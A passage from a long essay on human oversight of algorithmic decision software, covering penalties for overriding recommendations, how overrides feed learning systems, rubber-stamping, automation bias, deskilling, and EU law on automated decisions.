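An employer can also punish staff for departing from a machine's advice without waiting to see how their decisions turn out. The best-known accusations of this kind concern naviHealth, which the American insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The company manages care after hospital stays for older people on private Medicare plans. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre.

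In 2023 the news site STAT, citing internal documents and interviews with former employees, reported that naviHealth had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the software's prediction and later tightened the target to 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff who missed the target could face discipline or dismissal.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that it used the software in place of doctors' judgment, and that over 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth says that the software is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those about breach of contract and good faith go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

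Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it covers only patients who appealed. According to the lawsuit, only about one patient in 500 does so, and those who do probably have unusually strong cases, so the figure is not the software's error rate. A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 22.7% of requests for this kind of care in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. That finding doesn't establish how much of the rise came from the software or from the targets.

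If STAT's account is right, the target was a poor form of discipline, because a case manager who correctly saw that a patient needed five more days would have missed it by as much as one who was wrong. Blaming people for failed overrides is better in this respect, since the blame falls mostly on those who make mistakes.

### Penalties for relying on the machine

People can also be judged badly for using a machine. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with about 4,400 participants. People expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI at work than if they used some other tool. Participants who read about employees getting help from AI did judge them more harshly. In a hiring task, managers who rarely used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, but managers who frequently used it preferred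 candidates who did. The penalty also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

The experiments were about using AI in general, and accepting a recommendation that an employer supplies may look less lazy than asking a chatbot for help. But Almog and colleagues cite a related experiment in which workers relied on AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

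An officer may therefore face disapproval for following the software and blame for overriding it. Suppose that an officer who accepts a refusal loses 3 in colleagues' respect, while a failed override still brings an extra loss of 40 from blame. The officer lends if 10 − 100p is above −3, which means a risk below 13%. Without the disapproval, the cut-off would be 10%, so the disapproval undoes part of the damage from the blame. In a bank with no blame for failed overrides, the same disapproval would raise the cut-off to 21.7%, and officers would make loans with an expected loss to look independent.

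### When the cost is useful discipline

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that people judge the risk correctly, and then any extra cost does harm. The conclusion changes if people overrate their own judgment. Consider an officer who says 15% when the true risk is 25%. The loan they want to make would lose the bank 5 on average, and blame of 40 stops them from making it. More generally, if the true risk is k times the officer's estimate, the extra cost that leads to the right decision is

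D = 60(k − 1),

which is 40 when k is 5/3 and nothing when the officer is accurate.

Many people seem to need some restraint. In their bail study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. If nine officers out of ten underestimate risk as badly as the one above and the tenth is accurate, blame of 40 saves the bank 45 on ten such files and loses it 1. The bank would do better still by exempting the accurate officer, if it had enough past cases to identify that officer.

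Personal consequences also help more when people can respond to them by taking greater care. In the tennis study, officials made about 17% fewer mistakes on slower shots near the line after challenges began, although the estimate is uncertain. On serves, which average 150 km/h, they did not improve overall, and on serves landing within 20 mm of the line their mistakes rose by about 7 percentage points. This may be because officials could concentrate harder on a slow ball but could only change which way they guessed on a fast one. The judges approaching an election seem more like the officials watching serves, since they changed whom they detained without much effect on misconduct.

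Reminding people that they are accountable may do little to improve their decisions. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes an experiment in which 93 people chose between job candidates with help from a computer's suitability scores. They chose suitable candidates more often when told about the system's error rates and biases, but not when told that they were responsible for the final decision.

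Organisations can also go wrong by punishing each failure separately. If an accurate officer makes 20 loans with a 15% risk of default against the software's advice, about three will default and lose the bank 150, while the other 17 will earn it 170, for a net gain of 20. A manager who looks only at the three defaults will see an officer who ignored the machine and lost 150. McLaughlin and Spiess note that evaluators know more about the outcome than the person did when deciding, and that this may affect how they judge the person's reasoning even if they try to ignore it.

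The bank could reduce this problem by asking the officer for a reason at the time of the override and judging that reason before anyone knows whether the borrower repaid. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from two words on the phone. But the officer could write in a minute that the applicant paid off another loan last week and that the credit bureau hasn't recorded it yet, and the reviewer could check this the same day.

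## What overriding costs others when the system learns

The officer who lends because an applicant has just paid off another loan may also affect applicants and officers in other branches. This can happen if the bank uses a learning system, meaning software whose later outputs depend on data from earlier decisions. The effect travels in four steps:

1. The action changes, because the bank makes a loan that the software would have refused.
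2. The bank sees an outcome it would otherwise have missed, namely whether this applicant repays.
3. The applicant's details and result enter the data on which the bank trains the software.
4. After retraining, the software's estimates for similar applicants shift slightly in every branch.

Not every override has this effect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that there is no feedback loop if the same data would enter the training set whatever anyone decided. For example, a forecaster who overrides a computer's prediction of rain still finds out whether it rained.

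What an override costs other people is its external cost. Adding the personal cost, such as effort or blame, gives its social cost.

### Training on outcomes and training on decisions

A bank can train its software on outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, or on its officers' decisions. Suppose an officer approves a loan that the software recommended refusing, and the borrower defaults. If the software learns from outcomes, the default makes its estimates a little better. If it learns from decisions, it counts one more approval and becomes more likely to recommend the same mistake to other officers.

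If the officer instead refuses someone the software would have accepted, the first kind of software learns nothing, because there is no loan to repay. The second kind learns to refuse similar people, whether or not the officer was right.

Training on outcomes therefore seems safer, but outcomes are often slow or expensive to establish, and a hospital may have only its doctors' diagnoses to train on. Decisions can also produce outcomes that seem to confirm them. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) discusses this problem in predictions of who will recover after a cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have recovered, the patient dies, and software trained on that death may predict that similar patients will die too.

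### Outcomes that overrides reveal and hide

Suppose the bank gets 1,000 applications and its software recommends refusing 200 of them. If officers followed every recommendation, the bank would see 800 outcomes, none of them from people the software rated too risky. Now suppose officers grant 20 of the 200 and refuse 30 of the other 800. The bank gains 20 outcomes and loses 30, so it ends up with 790.

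The bank probably learns more from the 20 than it loses by missing the 30. The 20 are its only evidence about the people its software would refuse, while the missing 30 are less than 4% of a group it already knows well. But if the 30 were the only market traders who applied, the bank would learn nothing about market traders that year.

Researchers call these partial results selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in the case of defendants whom judges keep in jail.

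Twenty loans are not much evidence. Suppose the software expects 25% of the refused group to default, and 3 of the 20 borrowers do. Even if the software were right, there would be about a 23% chance of seeing 3 or fewer defaults. The officers also didn't choose these 20 at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that selective labels are harder to handle when the person deciding sees things that aren't in the algorithm's records. If officers picked people with good prospects that the software couldn't see, the other 180 are riskier than these 20.

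*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a method by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses variation between human decision makers to evaluate a model when many outcomes are missing. A bank could apply the idea by assigning applicants to loan officers at random. If a strict officer grants 80 loans out of 100 and 6 default, while a lenient one grants 90 and 9 default, the ten extra loans had about three defaults. Their default rate is about 30%, so the lenient officer is lending too freely. The comparison assumes that the lenient officer would have made all the loans the strict one did. It also requires officers to disagree, which they would no longer do if they all followed the software.

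### A gain for one branch and a loss for the rest

Suppose a factory is about to reopen in a small town, and the loan officer there lends to a former worker whom the software would have refused. The loan earns the branch 1 on average. When the bank retrains its software on the repaid loan, the software rates unemployed applicants as slightly safer everywhere, including in towns with no factory. If this costs each of the bank's 100 other branches 0.02, they lose 2 in total, and the bank is worse off by 1. If the override also took effort worth 0.3, its social cost is 2.3, against a benefit of 1.

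The officer was still right to make the loan. The harm came from using the loan's record to train software for other towns. The bank could avoid this harm by keeping the override and leaving the record out of the training data.

An override can also help others. Suppose a branch loses 1 on average by making a different loan, but the outcome improves the software's estimates enough that each of the other branches gains 0.02. The bank gains 1 overall, but an officer whose pay depends on the branch's results has good reason not to make the loan.

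Some evidence suggests that human corrections in one place can do harm elsewhere, but it comes from simulations. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) simulates two image generators that learn partly from each other's output and serve people with conflicting tastes. When one generator got all its selected training images from the other, adding images that people had chosen for the other tended to worsen its own results.

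The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to the workplace. A short-video platform tried to get people to go to bed by temporarily raising the ranking, between 1 and 5 a.m., of videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest. In effect, its staff overrode the recommendation software. Late-night use among targeted viewers rose by 14.75%, and their overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

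Luo and colleagues think the software had been showing some viewers too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The campaign produced the missing data, and the software then recommended more content of that kind. The experiment supports the idea that a temporary override can change what a learning system does later. But the increase was among the targeted viewers, so it doesn't show how much one employee's override harms colleagues.

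### Why a supervisor may never know which is better

Missing outcomes can also stop people from learning about a machine. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model a person supervising a machine that makes high-stakes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor tries to make the best choice for each patient and finds out whether the machine was right only if the biopsy goes ahead. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias, a term that *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to older research on diagnostic tests.

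For example, suppose 20% of patients are sick. A doctor knows that the machine is either good, flagging 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, or poor, flagging 70% and 30%. When a biopsy confirms a flag, the odds that the machine is good rise by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. When a biopsy contradicts a flag, the odds fall to a third of what they were.

Suppose the machine is good and the doctor follows it for 100 patients. It correctly flags 18 of the 20 sick patients and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 healthy ones. After these 26 biopsies, the doctor's odds that the machine is good have fallen by a factor of about 70, although it performed exactly as a good machine should. The doctor misses most of the evidence in the machine's favour because nobody checks the 72 healthy patients it didn't flag.

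The doctor eventually loses faith in the machine and biopsies only patients who look sick to the doctor. The machine didn't flag some of these patients, so the doctor learns from their biopsies when it was right not to flag someone. The doctor's trust recovers, the doctor starts following the machine again, and the cycle repeats.

The online appendix by de Véricourt and Gurkan gives the exact conditions. If the machine is better than the supervisor but few cases need action, the supervisor's belief swings back and forth forever. If the machine is worse and many cases need action, the supervisor may become permanently convinced that the machine is better. With the numbers above, "few" means below about 33% and "many" above about 65%. A bank finds out whether it was right only when it lends, and most applicants would repay, so wrongly trusting a poor model seems the greater danger for banks.

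These results come from a mathematical model, and they depend on the supervisor learning only from verified cases. A good machine in the example would flag about 26 patients in 100 and a poor one about 38, so a doctor who counted flags could tell the machines apart. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), Gurkan advises learning from the machine constantly instead of selectively. A bank could do this by lending to a few random applicants it would normally refuse, but a hospital can hardly biopsy people who seem healthy.

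### Retraining on people's decisions, again and again

An organisation that never sees the true answers has a harder problem. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, consider a firm that trains software to copy people's decisions, then gives it to the same people as an adviser. The firm trains the next version on the decisions they make with the software's help.

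Let u be the quality of the current software's answers, and let δ(u) be how much people improve on them. If the next version copies people's decisions perfectly, its quality will be

u + δ(u).

Each version of the software is better than the last if people improve its answers (δ is positive), and worse if they make them worse (δ is negative). Either way, the process ends at a stable point, where people no longer change the quality of the answers. There can be more than one stable point, and the firm can't tell a good one from a bad one by checking how closely the software's answers match its staff's, because the match is close at both.

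Sühr and colleagues tested part of this theory with a packing puzzle. Participants had three minutes to choose from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Computers can solve the puzzle exactly, so the researchers could score every answer against the best one. They analysed data from 1,289 of the 1,408 participants. Some participants got no help, and others got suggestions from one of six models of varying quality.

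People without help achieved 90.9% of the best possible value. With the worst model, which achieved about 72% alone, they achieved 89.4%. With the best model, which achieved 92% alone, they achieved 92.6%, a small improvement on the model that could have been chance. If a firm started with the worst model and retrained it on people's answers, the second version would achieve about 89%, and later versions would settle near 92%.

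People improved on most of the models, but many of their overrides made the packing worse. The screen showed the value of both the suggested packing and the participant's own, but people sometimes submitted the less valuable one. They overrode better models less often, but when they did, their own answer was much more likely to be worse than the suggestion. If a firm trained its next model on these answers, the bad overrides would hold back that model for everyone. Quality would have settled at a higher level if people had always submitted the better of the two packings. Bonuses didn't seem to help, since they made no clear difference to people who worked without suggestions.

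The experiment included no retraining. The researchers trained all six models on perfect solutions and estimated the results between the quality levels they tested. Real software would also copy people imperfectly. The 92% is therefore a rough prediction for one puzzle, and the downward spiral remains a theoretical possibility.

### When an override disrupts a joint plan

Overrides can also harm others even when the software learns nothing, because some recommendations make sense only as parts of a plan. Suppose a retailer has 100 coats and its software sends 50 to each of two stores. The first could sell 60 and the second 50. The first store's manager correctly thinks 50 is too few and takes 70. The first store then sells 60 coats and the second sells the remaining 30. Compared with the software's plan, the first store gains 10 sales, the second loses 20, and 10 coats go unsold. Taking 60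 would have moved 10 sales from the second store to the first without reducing the company's total.

A learning system can make the damage last. If the software treats sales as demand, it will estimate that the second store needs only 30 coats and send it fewer next year. The store ran out, so the software should treat 30 as the minimum demand.

Routing has the same problem. A delivery driver who swaps two stops might save ten minutes but arrive at a loading bay at the wrong time and hold up three other drivers for five minutes each.

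People who override can even change the advice that others get. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, point out that the value of a recommendation depends on how often people follow it and what they do when they don't. Suppose an ambitious route costs 1 when drivers follow it, but drivers who ignore it do something that costs 20. A cautious route costs 3 when they follow it and 5 when they don't. The ambitious route is better on average only if fewer than about 12% of drivers ignore it. If more do, the software should recommend the cautious route, and drivers who would have followed the ambitious one face a cost of 3 instead of 1.

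In Ma and colleagues' simulations of one car following another, software that allowed for drivers departing from its advice did better than software that ignored this. The driver responses were synthetic, so the simulations don't establish how large these losses are on real roads. Drivers should sometimes depart from the advice, such as when they find a bridge on the route closed. If a driver reports the closure, the software can redirect everyone else.

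### Overrides as a source of information

Doctors override 46% to 96% of computer alerts about medication, according to a review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals usually see this as a failure. Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, argue that an override can be the most valuable data a medical AI system produces, because an expert who knows the patient has chosen a different action and the hospital can often see what happened next.

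They sort overrides by cause into five types, each of which calls for a different response. They don't want software to copy every override. The table applies the five types to the bank.

| Type | Why the officer overrides | What the bank should do with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The officer knows about a pay rise that isn't in the file | Add pay rises to the data |
| Judgment | The officer has the same information but weighs it differently | Train the software on the disagreement |
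| Workflow | The officer has no time to arrange the loan this week | Leave it out of the training data |
| Protocol | A bank rule forbids loans to casinos | Add the rule to the software |
| Capability | The officer has never arranged this kind of loan and avoids it | Train or support the officer |

The last type matters because unskilled overrides can stop a system from giving good advice. Suppose 35 of 50 doctors override a recommendation to start a heart drug because they have never started a patient on it. Software that followed the majority would stop recommending the drug, even if it was the right treatment. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias and propose giving more weight to clinicians with more skill in that area.

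Once the software stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the software gets no new evidence that the recommendation was right. The override rate may fall, which looks like success. Weighting overrides by clinicians' skill can make this worse if the most skilled clinicians share a bad habit. Singh and colleagues therefore want to check the software against what happens to patients, and to bring back some abandoned recommendations occasionally as a test.

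Their proposal is plausible, but they report no results yet. It also assumes that software can infer why someone overrode it, often without an explanation from that person. Patients' outcomes may not show what effect an override had, because a patient who goes to hospital after one might have gone anyway.

Overrides can also be a cheap form of exploration, which means trying options that currently look worse to learn about them. In the example of 200 refused applicants with a 25% risk of default, lending to 20 at random would cost the bank 100 on average. If officers choose 20 with a 15% risk, the bank gains 20 on average and still gets 20 new outcomes. But the bank would learn more about the whole group from the random loans, so it may want some of each.

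### Recording the reasons

Even a good override can make the software's estimates worse if the reason for it isn't recorded. Suppose the officers pick 20 of the 200 because they know about recent pay rises, and only 10% of these borrowers default. The 20 loans earn the bank 80. If the bank retrains its software using only these loans as evidence about the refused group, the software may estimate a 10% default risk for everyone like the 200 and recommend lending to them all. But the 180 without pay rises have a default risk of about 27%, so lending to a similar 180 next year would lose the bank 1,080. If the data included the pay rises, the 20 loans would give no reason to change the estimate for the others.

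The bank should also keep records of the applicants it refused. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, shows in theory that people can sometimes learn the truth from incomplete records of others' decisions if they correct for the missing decisions before copying what they see. Deleting refused applications makes that correction harder.

A useful record would contain the recommendation, the officer's decision, the reason and, later, the outcome. Singh and colleagues want clinicians to enter their part of the record in one or two clicks, since even ten seconds is too long for someone handling dozens of recommendations an hour. But an officer in a hurry may pick the first reason on a short menu, and the software will then learn from a false reason.

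Collecting overrides for training doesn't mean anyone is checking the machine. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that learning loops are not designed for oversight. An officer's correction might improve next month's recommendations without helping an applicant whom another officer wrongly refused today.

### Whether overriding gets costlier as systems learn

Overriding seems likely to do more harm as a system improves, because a better system is right more often and more people may depend on it. The packing experiment supports the first reason, since overrides of better models were more likely to be mistakes. But participants saw the same items as the models, so they had no private information to contribute. People at work often do, and in the car parts experiment described earlier, overrides increased profits for products whose sales were growing.

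Singh and colleagues expect overrides to become more informative over time. As software improves, people should stop overriding it on cases it handles well, so the remaining overrides should mostly involve its blind spots. This would make each override more valuable to others, but the prediction is theoretical, as is the claim that overriding becomes more harmful.

An override's total effect on others can stay roughly the same as the number of users grows. If the bank's 100 branches each supply 1,000 files, one override is one record in 100,000 and affects 100 branches. With 200 branches, it is one record in 200,000 and affects 200 branches, so the total effect is about the same. An override does more harm or good when the software has few similar cases to learn from, as with the applicants it normally refuses.

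The experiments described here did not measure how much an employee's override harms others by changing what the system learns. A bank could estimate this by training two copies of its software, one on all its loans and one on all except those that officers made against the software's recommendation. It could then lend to a small random sample of applicants, including some whom both copies would refuse, and see which copy predicted their repayments better.

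## How approval can outlast real authority

A bank can require an officer's signature on every loan and still leave the officer with little say over who gets a loan. Aghion and Tirole explain how this happens between people, and Athey and her co-authors adapted their theory to AI. In the theory, a boss with formal authority chooses the project they like best if they find out what the options are worth. Otherwise, they accept what an informed subordinate proposes, because picking blindly could end in a large loss. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss could always say no.

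### Why a sensible officer checks less

Now put the officer in the boss's place and the software in the subordinate's. Let x be the chance that the officer works out what to do about an applicant, and s the chance that the software does. A choice the officer has worked out is worth 1 to the officer, and one the software has worked out is worth α, which is below 1 if its builders gave it slightly different aims. If neither works it out, nothing happens and the result is worth 0. The officer can therefore expect

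x + (1 − x)sα,

minus the effort of investigating. If that effort costs the officer x²/2, the best choice is

x = 1 − αs.

The table shows what this means when α is 0.95.

| Chance that the software finds the answer | Chance that the officer finds it and decides | Chance that the software's proposal decides | Value to the officer, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 23.8% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 14.5% | 77.0% | 0.87 |
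| 99% | 6.0% | 93.1% | 0.94 |

As the software improves, the officer goes from deciding about half the applications to deciding one in 17, and is better off for it. In this theory, accepting proposals unread, often called rubber-stamping, is a reasonable use of limited time.

It becomes a problem when the officer is wrong about the software. Suppose the software finds the answer 90% of the time, but an update makes it favour larger loans, so that its choices are worth only 0.6 to the officer. An officer who knew this would investigate much more and decide 46% of applications, getting 0.65 instead of the 0.60 they get by continuing to decide 14.5%. The officer may also take a long time to notice the change, because they can't see it in files they don't read.

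Workload and deadlines have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with more subordinates gives each of them less attention, and that a boss in a hurry makes only a cursory check. A boss who trusts the subordinate enough doesn't check at all.

They also find that a firm does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates show more initiative when they expect fewer of their proposals to be overruled. This benefit doesn't extend to software, which won't work harder when the officer is too busy to interfere. A bank that overloads its reviewers therefore loses control and gains only the saving in wages.

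### Two hundred signatures a day

Suppose the officer signs 200 loan decisions a day and needs 20 minutes to examine a file properly. Examining 20 files takes 400 minutes of an eight-hour day, which leaves 80 minutes for the other 180, or about 27 seconds each. The officer then has formal authority over all 200 decisions but real authority over at most 20 of them, and over fewer if the officer sometimes examines a file and still can't tell what to do.

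If 2% of the software's recommendations are wrong, the officer approves most of the mistakes. There are four mistakes a day, and 20 files picked at random contain 0.4 of them on average. An officer who spots 60% of the mistakes in the files they examine will stop about one every four days. If a referral rule sent the officer the 20 riskiest files, and these contained half the mistakes, the officer would stop about 1.2 a day but would still be deciding only a tenth of the cases.

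An officer can influence decisions on files they never read. If they notice that the software keeps misreading taxi drivers' income and get the bank to fix it, they affect every taxi driver who applies. But to do this, the officer must be able to change the software or persuade someone who can, and signing off on decisions doesn't give them either ability.

The number of overrides is a poor measure of real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, but they warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to fail. Software trained on a loan officer's past decisions could likewise stop recommending loans that the officer would refuse. The officer would then have no reason to override it, even though the officer's judgment had shaped its recommendations.

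### How better advice weakens review

Over several years, better software can change how many people check it and how well they check it. The table shows a branch that handles 200 files a day and cuts its staff as the software improves. Each officer examines 20 files at random. The remaining officers get worse at spotting mistakes because they see fewer of them. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the officers never override a correct recommendation.

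| | At first | Later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations a day | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Officers | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Files examined | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Mistakes spotted in examined files | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Overrides a day | 8 | About 1 | 0.16 |
| Mistakes that go through | 12 | About 7 | 3.84 |

By the end, the software makes a fifth as many mistakes as before, but the officer overrides it a fiftieth as often, about once every six working days.

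This also makes careful review look odd. Another branch with the same software that had kept its five officers and their skills would override 1.6 recommendations a day, ten times as many as the first branch. Head office might well ask what was wrong with its staff. Officers who already face personal consequences when they override would then have another reason not to.

The branch lets fewer bad decisions through than before and pays fewer people, so it has not obviously made a mistake. But it has lost protection against a fault in the software. If a bad update brought back the original 20 mistakes a day, the remaining officer would catch fewer than one of them, compared with eight at the start.

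*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask the person it replaced to check that the machine is working. Designers also tend to leave people with the tasks that were too difficult to automate.

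People can stop paying attention within minutes. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent. EDPS recounts that the operator was watching a television programme on her phone, and that Uber's system did not do enough to make sure she was watching the road.

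### Automation bias

People sometimes fail to catch a machine's mistake even when they have time to check. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite having seen it. A loan officer shows this bias if they read a file that contains evidence of a mistake and still approve the loan because the software recommended it, whereas an officer who skips the file because checking it isn't worth 20 minutes may be acting sensibly.

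An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023 comes close to isolating the bias, because the participants had to look at every case. According to EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI about how suspicious each one looked, and they were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%, so even they got most cases wrong when the AI was wrong.

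Explanations can make the problem worse, possibly because a plausible reason makes a bad recommendation more persuasive. EDPS also cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when they got a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

Evidence from actual workplaces is harder to interpret. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed its recommendations. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. That may be right, but officers would also frequently follow a tool that was usually correct. To tell the difference, someone would have to check what officers did when the tool was wrong.

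Automation bias isn't universal. The Kentucky judges, for example, often overrode the bail recommendations. But frequent overrides don't necessarily make someone a good reviewer.

### Loss of skill

People who stop doing a task may lose the ability to check it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths that could turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In procedures carried out without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

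That is a fall of about a fifth, among doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the researchers did not assign patients at random to the two periods, so something else may have changed, such as which patients had procedures without AI or how busy the doctors were. The study also can't show whether the doctors would recover their skill if they worked without AI for longer.

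The results fit with the earlier experiments, in which students who practised with unrestricted help did worse when they worked alone. But never learning a skill is different from losing one. A bank that hires new officers to approve the software's loans may have both problems, since the experienced officers get out of practice and the new ones never learn to judge loans themselves.

Skill loss matters when an organisation relies on a person to notice that the machine is wrong, or to take over if it fails. In other cases it may not matter. Few people need to do long division by hand once they have a calculator.

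### Review in name only

Some organisations give people the job of reviewing a machine's decisions and then make that job almost impossible. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different amounts of help. Advisers could override it. But EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

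Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets for how many went out. Staff could have stopped a wrong notice, but the targets gave them good reason not to spend time looking for one.

Reviewers may also share the faults they are meant to correct. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some got recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that wasn't. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests above fairness. More time and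 authority might not have changed that.

### Green's critique and the replies to it

Governments have often responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that, by assuming people can, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

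Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

Spatola (2026) points out in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, both in the White House's policy framework and in new state laws.

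One reply to Green is that review fails because organisations set it up badly, and that Green has shown only that bad oversight doesn't work. Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose work the EDPS adopts, say that effective oversight requires a reviewer with a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to override it and intentions that fit the role. Poland's advisers lacked the freedom to override decisions, and Robodebt's staff had the wrong incentives.

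That reply has some merit, but the radiologists had the images in front of them and nobody stopped them from rejecting the AI's suggestions. The four conditions look necessary but may not be sufficient. Green's proposal also allows human review where an agency can produce evidence that it works, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

A different objection is that institutions can rubber-stamp too. A public body that has to approve 200 algorithms and has time to examine only 20 would be in the same position as the officer. But it could spend months on one algorithm that affects a million people, while an officer has minutes for each person.

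Human review may also have value beyond accuracy. Someone refused a loan may want to explain their situation to a person who can respond. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the professional using the AI, when it also matters whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. An officer who signs 200 files without speaking to anyone doesn't give applicants that chance.

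### How AI can move decisions to the centre

Local staff can also lose real authority when head office gains information that only they used to have. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because much of the knowledge it needs is local and hard to pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think advanced AI weakens this argument by turning local knowledge into data that an organisation can copy and send, and by letting head office process far more of that data.

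Their theory compares a firm in which head office controls the assets with one in which local managers do. Head office can coordinate, but managers who control their own branch have more reason to invest in it, for example by learning what people in the neighbourhood like. Suppose there are N branches and head office can handle information from K of them. Let λ be the factor by which coordination raises the value of a manager's investment, and a the share of that value a manager could get without head office. Central control is certain to be better if

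λ > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 branches and a = 0.2, λ has to be above about 2.4 if head office can handle only half the branches, but only above 1.2 if AI lets it handle them all. Head office can handle a branch in this sense, though, only if the branch's knowledge can be passed on to it. When only the local manager can hold that knowledge, it is better, under the theory, to leave control with the manager.

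Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give an early example from the 1980s, when the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. The chain's co-founder said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each shop would stock.

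These examples show that information technology can centralise decisions, but they long predate modern AI, and firms centralise for other reasons too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that favour decentralisation. People may keep an advantage in rare cases with little data, and in reading a customer's face or voice. Local decisions can be faster, and laws may require them. AI could also give branches access to head office's knowledge. Still, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect centralisation to prevail where decisions depend heavily on each other.

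When a bank asks officers to record why they override its software, an officer who writes down that a factory is about to reopen improves the software's data and gives head office information it lacked. If the bank collects enough of these reasons, it may no longer need the officer to make the decision. It might still want the officer's signature, because the law can treat a decision differently when a person has made it.

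### What European law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under European regulators' guidance, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, a bank can't avoid the rule just by having someone click a button, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it.

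The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would be answerable under Article 22, because the agency could say the lender had decided, and the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

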